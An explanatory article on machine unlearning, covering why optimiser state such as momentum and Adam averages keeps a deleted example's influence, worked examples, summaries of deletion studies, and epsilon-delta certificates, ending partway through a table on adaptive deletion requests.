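# Machine unlearning when training is path-dependent: can the removal of an example be guaranteed?

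## What is machine unlearning, and what does an optimiser remember?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to turn a trained model into the model that training would have produced without certain examples. Those examples might be one patient's scans, bad data that an attacker added to a spam filter's training set, or a book whose licence has expired. The obvious method is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data. For a large model, that can take about as much computation as the first training run, so researchers look for methods that need less computation and produce the same model, or one provably close to it.

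Call an example whose influence someone wants gone the deleted example, and the rest of the training set the retained data.

### Why people want it

The most familiar reason for unlearning is a request to withdraw data. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them had received from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn and wanted researchers to stop using their data, but researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. European data-protection law also gives people a right to erasure, but lawyers and researchers still dispute whether that right covers trained models (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*).

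Deleting a person's data only from the database may not protect them, because a model already trained on the data can reveal information about them. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) cites an attack on a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. An attacker who had the model and a few demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (cleverhans, 2020) notes that deep networks also memorise some of their training data without anyone intending it.

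Bad data is another motive for unlearning. If attackers have polluted a malware detector's training set, its owner wants the detector that clean data would have produced. People can also pollute data by accident. A member of Cao and Yang's laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The laptop owner's phone kept showing him news about the programme even after he deleted the search from his history.

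Licensing disputes can also require a developer to remove data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper about the overuse of the word "unlearning", mentions the copyright suits against OpenAI and Meta and adds a harder case. Suppose a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions it had no right to use, and must later remove their influence. The model should no longer be able to recite the solutions. If they also made it better at mathematics in general, that improvement is part of their influence and should be removed too, unless the retained data alone would have produced it.

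### The retrained model as the reference

Ginart and colleagues illustrate successful unlearning with a model that diagnoses disease from the data of n patients. After one patient's data is deleted, the model should look as if it had been trained on only the other n − 1. Retraining from scratch without the deleted data meets this standard by construction, and Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) call it the undisputed baseline in *Unrolling SGD*. An unlearning method should be compared with the counterfactual run, which is the training run that would have happened without the deleted example.

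By this standard, a model can unlearn an example perfectly and still get it right. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) illustrates this with a toy dataset of shapes from which someone deletes two circles and a star. The retrained model still recognises the deleted circles because plenty of other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star because few other stars are left. Deletion should also change the model's answer for a photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair", since a network would give that label only if it had trained on the photograph. An engineer needs the retrained model to find out which of these cases applies.

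### Removal is not suppression

Much recent work on language models is called unlearning but aims to suppress particular content in a model's outputs, which Bogen and colleagues distinguish from removing the effect of particular training data on the model. Yoon and colleagues sort the suppression methods by intent. Some methods lower the probability of particular sentences. Others scramble the network's internal representations of a topic, overwrite one fact with another, or train the model to reply that it doesn't know. Still others put a filter around the model and leave its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged.

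These methods don't aim to reproduce the counterfactual run, though they may do their own job well, and the usual scores can hide the difference. Many benchmarks measure how much a model's answer overlaps with a reference answer and count less overlap as better forgetting, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. A model retrained without the data might well give a partly correct answer, so a perfect score can be a sign that the two models differ. Yoon and colleagues also collect findings that the "forgotten" content comes back when someone rephrases the question, trains the model a little further, or merely stores its weights at lower precision.

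Removing data doesn't guarantee that a model's outputs are suppressed either. Bogen and colleagues observe that a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training set and still get a model that can draw something very like him. Likewise, a guarantee that the model matches a retrained one is of little use to someone worried about weapons recipes if the retrained model can also produce the recipe. This is a decent reason to research output control, which *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats as the priority. But controlling outputs doesn't meet the Biobank participant's request, which concerned the use of her data.

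Even researchers who want to standardise the vocabulary use "unlearning" differently. Yoon and colleagues would reserve it for the removal of a precisely specified set of examples. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and would keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept, including instances that nobody listed. Both groups agree that these are different problems. The question of guarantees is clearest in the older sense of the word, the removal of specified examples, because that problem has a definite reference model.

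### From sums to iterations

Bogen and colleagues trace the idea of machine unlearning to work by Cauwenberghs and Poggio, more than two decades ago, on "decremental learning" for support vector machines, a type of classifier. Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, along with a method for learning algorithms that use the training data only through a few sums. A naive Bayes classifier, for instance, is calculated from counts such as how many malicious programs contain a given feature and how many harmless ones do. Subtracting the deleted example from the saved counts and recomputing the probabilities gives a result identical to retraining. On a JavaScript malware detector called Zozzle, this took just under a second, against 26 hours for retraining.

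Removing an example is harder when the algorithm works in rounds. Cao and Yang noted that if the deleted example changes one iteration, "all subsequent iterations may deviate". They proposed subtracting the example from the final round's sums and resuming the algorithm from there until it converges. This works for a learner with only one possible end point, since any starting point leads there. They tried it on a detector of malicious PDF files, which needed 2.4 iterations on average instead of 42. But that detector was a support vector machine, which has a single end point, and its largest dataset held 65 files. Cao and Yang conceded that the method may be incomplete when the algorithm fails to converge, or converges somewhere that retraining never would. They expected such cases to be rare, but they are common for large neural networks, which have many possible end points and often stop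 training on a schedule.

Ginart and colleagues defined removal precisely in 2019. Many training algorithms use random numbers, so they required the updated model to have the same probability distribution as one retrained without the deleted data. They built two algorithms that meet this standard for k-means clustering, which divides data into k groups around k centres. One of them rounds each centre to a grid. Removing a single point from a large group usually shifts the average too little to change the rounded value. The algorithm checks this against records saved during training and retrains if the value would have changed. Across six datasets, the two methods made deletion more than 100 times faster on average. Deletion must also correct the saved records, as it must in any system that stores more than its final model.

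### A training run, step by step

Neural networks are trained in rounds. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its weights and written w. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is on given examples. The gradient, written g, is a list of how steeply the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly. To reduce the loss, the training program moves the weights a small step against the gradient in each round.

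It would be slow to compute the gradient over the whole dataset every time. So stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small group of examples, a minibatch, computes the average gradient on that group, and takes a step:

w ← w − ηg

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The program then draws another minibatch and repeats the update, often many thousands of times. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run from which training can resume.

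The important thing about this loop is that each step starts where the last one ended. Write w₀ for the initial weights and g₁(w₀) for the first minibatch's gradient at those weights. The first two steps are then:

w₁ = w₀ − ηg₁(w₀)

w₂ = w₁ − ηg₂(w₁)

Suppose the deleted example was in the first minibatch. Without it, w₁ would have been different. The second minibatch didn't contain the example, but the program computes its gradient at w₁, so in general that gradient would have been different too. The result is therefore path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the order and history of training as well as on the data.

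### What the optimiser stores

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates to the model's weights. Plain SGD carries only the weights from one step to the next. Most other optimisers also store extra numbers, called the optimiser state, and this storage is what "remember" loosely refers to.

Momentum adds one stored number per weight, m. In the form that *Why Momentum Really Works* uses, each step does two things:

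m ← βm + g

w ← w − ηm

The constant β lies between 0 and 1, with 0.9 and 0.99 as typical values. Setting it to zero gives plain SGD. Otherwise m is a running total of past gradients in which older ones count for less: the latest gradient, plus β times the one before, plus β² times the one before that, and so on. Each step uses this total to update the weights, so an example's gradient keeps moving them after its minibatch has passed. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used library, its version of this rule differs subtly from some others. The common alternative multiplies the gradient by the learning rate before adding it to m, which gives different weights if the learning rate changes during training. A description of the counterfactual run therefore has to specify which version it uses.

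Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, stores two numbers per weight. One is an average of past gradients and the other an average of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Because both averages start at zero, Adam corrects them at step t, dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ to get m̂ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ to get v̂. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂, so v averages over many more past steps than m. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) describes Adam as the default optimiser in deep learning.

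The division makes Adam awkward for unlearning. Momentum simply adds the deleted example's gradient to the stored total. Adam also includes it in v, which scales the steps for later gradients, including those from unrelated examples. Kingma and Ba point out that multiplying every gradient by ten would leave the steps unchanged, because the factor cancels (ignoring ε). This is convenient for training, but it also means that an example's effect on a step isn't simply proportional to its gradient.

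MicroAdam, a memory-saving variant of Adam that Hudişteanu and colleagues build on, keeps a window of recent gradients in place of the long averages, and stores only the largest entries of each gradient, around 1%. It adds the other entries to a separate buffer for later use, so part of a gradient can remain in the buffer after the gradient has left the window. A quasi-Newton method estimates the shape of the loss from stored curvature pairs, each of which records how far the weights moved in a step and how much the gradient changed as a result. A replay buffer stores past data or experience from which a learner keeps drawing its training batches.

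According to the PyTorch tutorial *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a checkpoint for resuming training is often two to three times the size of the model alone. This is consistent with momentum storing one extra number per weight and Adam storing two. Running the finished model requires only the weights.

### Where the influence can sit

For some models, deleting an example from the database is enough to remove it. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored cases, so a deleted case no longer affects its output. A neural network doesn't look up stored examples. During training, each example causes small changes to the weights, which mix with the changes from all the others, and the weights don't record which example caused which change. Deleting an example from the database keeps it out of future training runs but doesn't change the weights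 of a network already trained on it.

The influence of the deleted example can sit in several places:

- the weights, which took in its gradient and then every later step that started from the altered position;
- the optimiser state, meaning momentum's m, Adam's m and v, a window of recent gradients or a set of curvature pairs;
- a replay buffer, which may hold the example itself, and a target network, an older copy of the weights that some reinforcement learners use to compute what they train towards;
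- data that the system collected or generated later, while its weights already bore the example's influence;
- checkpoints from any point after the example first appeared;
- choices made along the way, such as which features a detector looks at or when to stop training. Cao and Yang had to re-score Zozzle's features after each deletion for this reason.

The training state consists of the weights and optimiser state, plus any replay buffer and target network. How much of it matters depends on what the owner does next. If a company ships the weights and never trains the model again, users never receive the momentum total, m, although it has already affected the weights. If training resumes, m matters directly. Suppose an engineer catches the deleted example one step after it was used, restores the earlier weights exactly, and continues training without resetting m. The next step subtracts ηm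 from the weights, and m still includes the deleted example's gradient.

An engineer with unlimited compute could retrain without the example that has to be removed. Everyone else has to work from a finished run and whatever records it kept. Can they produce the training state that a run without that example would have reached, or one provably hard to distinguish from it, using less compute than retraining?

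## How does an example's influence persist after its gradient is gone?

Suppose a training run used the deleted example once, several thousand steps ago. The optimiser state may no longer contain any trace of that example's gradient, but the weights still differ from those of the same run without the example. Separating direct from indirect influence helps explain why.

Direct influence is the example's own gradient, curvature pair or record while the training state still holds it. Indirect influence is any change the example caused that remains after that record is gone: the position of the weights, the gradients computed there, and any data the system collected afterwards. An engineer can locate a direct record and delete it, subtract it or wait for it to fade, but indirect influence is much harder to deal with. In their survey *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis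 (2026) similarly distinguish explicit from implicit memory, and observe that the implicit kind has "no named buffer to read off".

### How long the direct record lasts

In momentum's running total, a gradient from h steps ago has βʰ of its original weight. With β = 0.9, it loses half its weight in under 7 steps and falls below 1% after 44. A squared gradient fades far more slowly from v, Adam's average of squared gradients. With β₂ = 0.999, it loses half its weight in about 693 steps and falls below 1% after about 4,600. Most training runs pass over the dataset many times, and each pass adds a fresh gradient from the example, so we count these steps from the last time the program used it.

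Other optimisers store their history differently. L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, keeps a fixed number of curvature pairs and discards the oldest as new ones arrive. If it keeps ten, an example's pair is gone after ten more are added. The online Newton step adds a matrix built from each gradient to a running sum, so each gradient's contribution stays in the sum for the whole run. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also list stores outside the optimiser, such as the running averages in batch-normalisation layers (which rescale a network's internal signals) and the smoothed copies of the weights that some training programs keep.

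An optimiser's memory of a gradient can have lasting effects even if it fades quickly, so an engineer using momentum can't just wait 44 steps for an example's influence to disappear. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, show that an optimiser with fading memory behaves approximately like one with no memory that is minimising a slightly different loss. Their result concerns training as a whole, but a single example's lasting influence can be traced through its effect on the next gradient.

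### How one update changes the next gradient

If the deleted example was in minibatch A, it also affects the gradient of the next minibatch, B, which the program computes at the shifted weights. For a small step of plain SGD, B's gradient is approximately

g_B(w − ηg_A) ≈ g_B(w) − ηH_B g_A

Here H_B is the Hessian, a table of how much each entry of B's gradient changes when each weight changes. If the model had only one weight, H_B would be a single number, the curvature. The last term contains the deleted example's indirect influence, because g_A includes that example's gradient.

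In a model with one weight and a loss of constant curvature h, each later SGD step multiplies the gap between the actual and counterfactual runs by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. The gap shrinks if the loss is shaped like a valley (h > 0) and the steps aren't too long, and it grows if the loss is shaped like the top of a hill (h < 0). A training step that brings two nearby runs closer together is called a contraction, and many proofs about unlearning depend on it.

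The Hessian term can be large. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained a small network on modular arithmetic and estimated how much of its gradient came from the order of the examples. Even when the examples were shuffled, the order-dependent part made up about 85% of each epoch's cumulative gradient norm (a measure of total size). Under shuffling, most of these contributions cancel over many steps, so the 85% figure does not measure how much order affects the finished model. The experiment also covered only one artificial task, and LeDoux reordered examples without deleting any. Still, the result is a reason not to assume the term is negligible.

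### A worked example with momentum

Momentum combines both kinds of influence, and a single weight is enough to show how. Suppose η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, and two runs are identical except that, in one run, the deleted example adds 1 to the gradient of one minibatch. We only need to track the differences between the runs, Δw for the weight and Δm for the momentum total.

If the loss is a straight slope, the gradient is the same everywhere, so a shift in the weight can't change later gradients. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the deleted example moves the weight by 0.1 in its own update, 0.09 in the next and 0.081 in the one after, for an eventual total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. After ten updates the weight has moved by 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The momentum totals with and without the example still differ by 0.39, which will shift the weight by the other 0.35.

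Suppose an engineer notices the problem at this point. Moving the weight back by 0.65 undoes the example's effect so far, and removing its share from the momentum total prevents the remaining 0.35. Both corrections are needed to match the counterfactual run, and on a straight slope they match it exactly. Resetting the whole total to zero would also erase the gradients from retained data. If those had been a steady 1 for a long time, the total would be about 10, and the reset would remove 9 units of movement that the counterfactual run would have made.

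With curvature, the gap in the weight feeds back into the gradients:

Δm ← βΔm + hΔw

Δw ← Δw − ηΔm

| Curvature h | Weight gap after 10 updates | Momentum gap after 10 updates | Weight gap after 50 updates | Long-run change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.65 | 0.39 | −0.99 | settles at −1 |
| 1 | 0.015 | −0.65 | 0.009 | × 0.949 a step |
| −0.1 | −0.77 | 0.67 | −10.5 | × 1.065 a step |

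With curvature 1 the two runs do converge, but more slowly than the momentum buffer decays. The gap between them shrinks by a factor of about 0.949 a step, against 0.9 for the buffer, so it takes about 88 steps to lose 99% of its size instead of 44. The gap also oscillates as it shrinks. After ten updates the weights of the two runs differ by only 0.015, but their momentum totals still differ by 0.65, and four updates later the gap between the weights is ten times larger. Comparing only the weights after ten updates would therefore wrongly suggest that the influence had almost vanished.

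With curvature −0.1, further training widens the gap between the weights by about 6.5% a step, doubling it every 11 steps. The gap is more than 7 by the time the deleted gradient's own share of the buffer has dropped below 1%.

A real network has many weights, its loss curves differently in different directions, and the curvature changes during training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how changing such a network's weights affects the solution it reaches. They trained an image classifier, made two copies at some point in training, changed the weights of one, and trained both on identical batches with all other randomness fixed. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, meaning that the loss rose along the straight line between them. The effect was much weaker for changes made just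 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still had an effect.

One of the disturbances Kwok and colleagues used was a rescaled gradient from an extra minibatch, which reasonably approximates adding or removing data. When the deleted example first appeared may therefore matter a great deal. They also found that the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so the growing case in the table can't be extrapolated over a whole training run. The rules aren't universal, since training with Adam made the networks less stable, and longer pre-training sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning.

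A large gap between the actual run and the counterfactual run shows that subtracting one old gradient can't produce the counterfactual weights. The finished model may still reveal little about the deleted example, because if changing one weight can alter the course of training, a rounding error might too.

### Why influences under Adam don't add up

With momentum, if the loss has no curvature, the effect of deleting two examples is the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone, so an engineer can treat each example separately. With Adam, the effects don't add this way even without curvature, because Adam divides by the square root of v, its running average of squared gradients.

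The simplest case is Adam's first step. After the correction for starting at zero, m̂ equals the gradient and v̂ equals its square, so the weight moves by η whatever the gradient's size (ignoring ε), and only the gradient's sign affects the step. Suppose a minibatch contains one retained example with gradient 1 and one deleted example. If the deleted gradient is 5, removing the example changes the average from 3 to 1, which leaves the step unchanged. If the deleted gradient is −3, the average goes from −1 to 1 and the step reverses.

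Later in training, an example's effect under Adam unfolds more slowly and can reverse direction. Suppose a weight's gradient has been a steady 1 for a long time, so the weight moves by η at every update. In one minibatch, the deleted example raises the gradient to 10. With the usual settings, m jumps from 1 to 1.9, which moves the weight about nine extra ordinary steps over the next few dozen updates. But v also rises, from 1 to about 1.1, which shortens later steps, at first by nearly 5%. The shortening fades with v's half-life of 693 steps. It cancels the extra push after roughly 200 updates, and in the long run the weight ends up about 39 ordinary steps behind where it would have been without the example, even though the example's gradient pointed the same way as all the others.

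The engineer also could not work out the effect of two such examples by doubling the effect of one. One example alone shortens the updates by a total equivalent to about 48 steps. Two in the same minibatch raise the gradient to 19. Because v averages squared gradients, the total shortening is then equivalent to about 160 steps.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* that the additive picture can fail badly. A data Shapley value scores a training example by how much adding it to different subsets of the data improves a model on average. They estimated these scores by retraining the same network on many subsets, once with SGD and once with Adam, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.06. Scores from a formula that assumes SGD had a correlation of about 0.11 with the true contributions under Adam.

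The paper's own formula for Adam does far better, with a correlation above 0.99, but that figure is for the effect of a single update, with the stored averages from earlier steps held fixed. Even the SGD formula reached 0.84 on that test. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in what happens over the following steps, which the test leaves out by holding the averages fixed.

### Swapping the stored averages between runs

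If the optimiser state carries influence of its own, replacing it should change later training even when the weights stay the same. Takahashi (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, tested this on small networks that compressed noisy observations of two signals into two numbers and then reconstructed both signals. The networks were trained in pairs from a common ancestor. One network in each pair saw a favoured signal more precisely, while the other gave errors on that signal more weight. After 500 updates, the two groups reconstructed the signals about equally well on average.

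Takahashi then trained both for ten updates under conditions that favoured the other signal. The networks with a precise view of the originally favoured signal gave up their specialisation faster, by 0.197 on an index of which signal a network reconstructs better. Exchanging m between partners, with the weights fixed, barely changed this difference (0.198). Exchanging v changed it to −0.127, meaning the other group adapted faster. Resetting Adam reduced it to 0.010.

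This is strong evidence that v matters in these networks, but Takahashi didn't delete any examples, and the difference between the two groups had disappeared by 500 updates. Resetting Adam didn't remove all of the influence either. Fifty updates after the reset, a difference of 0.027 had appeared, which must have come from the weights. In some variants with a shorter-lived v, the reset made the difference between the groups larger.

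Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, found that m was the important average in small language models. The experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model with a preference for owls writes sequences of bare numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers can pick up some of the preference. Xu stopped training on the teacher's numbers, copied parts of the student's training state into a matched control run, then trained the copies on the same unrelated data.

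Copying only m did not immediately change the weights or outputs, but a growing difference appeared in the weights over the next updates. Copying m and the weights together reproduced nearly all of the difference between the two runs, while copying v alone reproduced almost none of it.

The two results probably don't contradict each other. Takahashi's groups trained under different conditions for 500 updates, and one group's v summed to only about 56% of the other's. Xu studied a brief difference between two similar sets of numbers, which may hardly have changed the size of the gradients. An unlearning method for Adam can't assume that either average is harmless.

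Xu also found that checking for removal by testing a model's behaviour can miss a difference that remains in the weights. Starting from the same stored difference, Xu continued training along three deliberately constructed routes. The owl preference score moved by −0.658 on one, +0.658 on another and only +0.008 on the third. The third route still left a sizeable difference in the weights, which a test of owl preference would have missed.

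Resetting the optimiser sometimes improves learning, but it doesn't undo the old data's effect on the weights. In reinforcement learning, where the training target keeps changing, Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, describe old values of m and v as "contamination" and found that resetting them often improved an agent's play on 12 Atari games.

### What happens when someone deletes examples

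The experiments so far disturb or swap parts of a training state. In two simulation studies with optimisers that store curvature, Kennon Stewart deletes examples and compares the result with the counterfactual run.

The simpler one, *Shape of Memory* (Stewart, 2026), uses the online Newton step, which keeps a matrix A, the running sum mentioned earlier, and multiplies each gradient by its inverse before updating the weights. Stewart ran a two-weight model for 400 rounds with 20 random seeds and, at round 200, deleted the ten most recent observations. Judged by regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed weights in hindsight, the learner recovered in 0.05 rounds on average. But its matrix remained misaligned with the counterfactual matrix, and its weights continued along a different path.

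Stewart also tried shrinking A by different amounts at the moment of deletion. None of these treatments recreated the counterfactual matrix, and the results varied too much between seeds to show which treatment was best. Without any shrinking, the largest later deviation averaged 1.35, with a standard deviation of 6.22. The study does show that good performance after a deletion is poor evidence of a matching state.

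The larger study, Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, tests several possible repairs for online L-BFGS. It uses synthetic data streams with convex losses, so the loss has no hilltops like the one in the worked example. By default, the model has 25 dimensions and stores 10 curvature pairs. After 500 of 5,000 events, Stewart deletes five examples, applies a repair, and continues training alongside a counterfactual run that skipped them. The error at each step combines the distance between the two runs' weights with the difference in how their stored pairs transform a gradient, and Stewart sums it over the remaining 4,500 events.

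| Repair | Mean cumulative error | Median cumulative error | Mean ratio to doing nothing | Configurations where it beat doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.69 × 10⁷ | 444,000 | 1.00 | – |
| Correct the weights only | 5.62 × 10⁷ | 437,000 | 16.99 | 57% |
| Reset the curvature memory | 1.53 × 10⁷ | 445,000 | 3.49 | 37% |
| Re-execute a short window | 1.56 × 10⁷ | 1.07 | 0.63 | 46% |
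| Re-execute a window five times as long | 1.49 × 10⁷ | 0.00 | 0.40 | 77% |

Correcting only the weights initially brought them closer to the counterfactual, reducing the median gap from 186 to 100, and it beat doing nothing in most configurations. But the old curvature pairs no longer fitted the corrected weights, and in some configurations this mismatch disrupted later training so much that the mean error more than tripled.

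Stewart calculates each ratio in the table within a matched configuration and then averages the ratios, so the few configurations with huge errors don't dominate. The results therefore differ from the quotients of the listed averages. Dividing 5.62 by 1.69 gives 3.3, for example, where the table has 17. Resetting the memory is about 9% better than doing nothing by mean error, and Stewart describes it as a partial improvement, but it is about three and a half times worse by mean ratio and helped in barely more than a third of configurations. Re-execution looks much better by ratio than by mean error. The longer window matched the counterfactual exactly in 56% of configurations, but the remaining failures were so large that its mean error is only 12% below that of doing nothing.

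The exact numbers deserve little weight, because they come from small simulations by one author and the paper is sometimes inconsistent. For example, window re-execution is the weakest method on the logistic streams according to one figure caption, but a table lists the longer window with a median error of zero on the same streams.

The pattern of failures is more convincing because it matches the distinction between direct and indirect influence. When the deleted examples were the five most recent, their curvature pairs were still in memory, and re-executing even the short window recovered the counterfactual state. When Stewart chose the five at random, their pairs had usually left the memory before the deletion. Dropping contaminated pairs then had no effect because none were left, and the median gap stayed at 188. The gap did shrink once the contaminated pairs had left the memory, but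 slowly, and some of it remained long afterwards. With some memory sizes, it grew for a while right after the deletion before shrinking, although the certificate in the same paper assumes that every update is a contraction.

Re-execution succeeds where the other repairs fail because it regenerates the weights and the curvature pairs together from the same events, but it has to start far enough back. With 20 curvature pairs, re-executing the last 100 events matched the counterfactual in every configuration, while with 5 or 10 pairs, re-executing the last 25 or 50 events matched it in only a third of configurations.

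## What would count as a guarantee that an example is gone?

Stewart could measure how well each repair worked because the simulations included the counterfactual run. An engineer with a real model rarely has that run, so the guarantee has to come from a proof. The proof might show that the whole training state, only the weights, or only the model's predictions match those of the counterfactual run, either exactly or approximately.

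### Exact matches

The strongest candidate is an identical training state. After unlearning, every weight and every other stored number equals its value in the counterfactual run, which is trained without the example, so all later training on the same data is identical too. This standard makes sense only if the counterfactual run is fully specified, including its random numbers and the order of its data. The usual way to meet it is to rerun the training without the example.

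An identical distribution of models is a weaker guarantee, but often a sufficient one. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a different random seed changes the initial weights and the order of the minibatches, so two models retrained on the same data differ slightly. An engineer who retrains from scratch without the example, using a new seed, has certainly removed it, even though the new weights differ from those the old run would have produced without it. This retraining meets the definition from Ginart and colleagues because the definition compares distributions rather than individual models. That also means nobody can confirm a match by inspecting one finished model.

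Both of these count as exact unlearning.

### Epsilon and delta

Certified unlearning lets the two distributions differ by a limited amount. The condition comes from differential privacy, a field that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person's record. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, use the standard form. For every set S of possible models,

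P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(reference model is in S) + δ

P(reference model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in S) + δ

The reference model here is usually one retrained on the retained data. This ε is unrelated to the small constant in Adam. If both ε and δ are zero, the distributions are identical.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. If 10% of retrained models would correctly diagnose a particular patient, then between 3.7% and 27% of unlearned models would do so. An observer who starts with even odds on whether a model came from unlearning or retraining can become at most 73% sure by studying it. With ε = 0.1 the limit is about 52%. With ε = 5 the guarantee is very weak, because the limit is over 99%.

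The limit is looser for an observer who wants to know which of two possible records the company deleted. Each possibility can differ from the same reference by a factor of up to 2.7, so the two can differ from each other by a factor of up to 7.4. The observer can then become up to 88% sure which record was deleted.

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) describes δ as accounting for the probability that the guarantee fails. δ has to be very small, because a method that retrains properly 99 times out of 100 and otherwise returns the original model unchanged satisfies the inequalities with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

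The inequalities also show why certificates need randomness. Suppose training and unlearning are both deterministic and their results differ only in the tenth decimal place of one weight. Let S contain just the retrained weights. Retraining gives weights in S with probability 1 and unlearning with probability 0, so no ε satisfies the inequalities unless δ is 1. Adding random noise to the weights makes the two distributions overlap.

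A certificate requires proving these inequalities, but most current research tests them empirically, according to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024). For example, a competition at the NeurIPS conference compared entries by fixing δ at a small value and computing an ε for each (*Are we making progress in unlearning?*, 2024).

### Similar predictions

If two models have indistinguishable weights, their predictions are indistinguishable too, because the program calculates predictions from the weights. The reverse doesn't hold, as Xu's experiment with the owl preference showed. Mu and Klabjan mention an earlier proposal called "weak unlearning", which requires only that a model's outputs be indistinguishable.

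*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) offers a different guarantee about predictions. During training, the method saves extra information about how the result would respond to small changes in the weight given to each example. Later it can estimate a chosen output of the counterfactual model, such as the probability that it would produce a particular sentence. The estimate has a proven error bound if the output is "stable", meaning roughly that it doesn't react too sharply to small changes in the training data. Gunn found such stability in a few experiments on microgpt, a very small language model. Storage grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times the space.

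This guarantee is stricter than (ε, δ)-indistinguishability in one respect, because it fixes all the random numbers and so concerns one particular counterfactual run. But it only provides information about that run. It leaves the original weights unchanged, with the deleted example's influence still in them.

### The published model and the internal state

Neel and colleagues also distinguished the model a company publishes from everything its training system stores. Their method handles a long sequence of deletion requests. After each request, it trains the model a little further on the current data, then adds noise to the weights before publishing them.

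The system can keep a secret copy of the weights without noise and start the next update from it, but the certificate then covers only the published model. Or it can discard those weights and start from the noisy published ones, so that the certificate covers everything the system keeps. Neel and colleagues call this second option "perfect" unlearning, though it need not be exact, since ε and δ can still be above zero.

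Perfect unlearning requires extra computation because each update has to recover from the noise added earlier. The extra computation is small if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it has a single valley with some minimum curvature everywhere. Accuracy and running time then keep the same general trade-off, provided the number of steps per update grows at least with the logarithm of the number of weights. For convex losses without that minimum curvature, these techniques didn't appear to give a useful perfect method.

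Those algorithms use plain gradient descent, so the weights are the only state the optimiser carries from one update to the next. With momentum, it also carries the momentum total. In the earlier worked example on a straight slope, an engineer who moved the weight back but left the momentum total unchanged would match the counterfactual weight exactly, so a certificate for the published model could correctly give ε = 0. But at the next update the leftover momentum would move the weight 0.035 away from its counterfactual value, so the certificate would not hold for the resulting checkpoint.

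A certificate for the whole training state stays valid when training continues. If an engineer runs the same further training on two indistinguishable states, the results are at least as hard to tell apart, because the later steps can use only the information in those states. So a company that keeps training needs to certify the weights, the optimiser state and any old checkpoint it might restore.

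### When small leaks add up

A company could keep its secret state and certify each new model separately before publishing it. Chourasia and Shah (2023) object in *Forget Unlearning* that a stored partial computation can leak a little of the deleted record into every later release. The separate certificates limit what each model reveals but not what the whole series reveals.

Suppose a hospital publishes a daily count of patients with some condition and adds fresh noise each day, enough to hide a difference of one patient with ε = 1. A patient withdraws, and the hospital removes her from the count. But its system keeps a secret bit, 1 if she had the condition and 0 if not, and adds it to every later count. Each day's figure still satisfies ε = 1 on its own. But someone who knows the true count for the remaining patients can average the figures, and after 100 days the noise in the average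 has a standard deviation of only about 0.14, so a constant shift of 1 is obvious.

Chourasia and Shah's own proof uses a leak that shrinks to 1/j at the jth release, and doesn't quite show that the observer learns the record. The worst-case evidence grows without limit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. Typical evidence grows more like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which has a finite total, so the observer never becomes certain. The constant bit avoids this problem, so the objection still holds.

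Neel and colleagues acknowledge that keeping state secret requires extra trust in the system's security. Their published models are also differentially private, which protects people from an observer who sees a small number of the models, but not from one who sees an unlimited series. Optimisers also store partial computations, and some of these, such as the matrix in the online Newton step, permanently retain gradients from deleted examples.

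### Requests that react to the model

Chourasia and Shah's other objection applies even to a company that retrains from scratch after every request. Suppose each record is one of the numbers −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the "model" is the sum of the records. To delete records, the company retrains exactly by recomputing the sum from the ones that remain. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks to have it deleted. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

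| Original records | First published sum | Records deleted | Records left | New published sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2, −1 | 2 | 2 |
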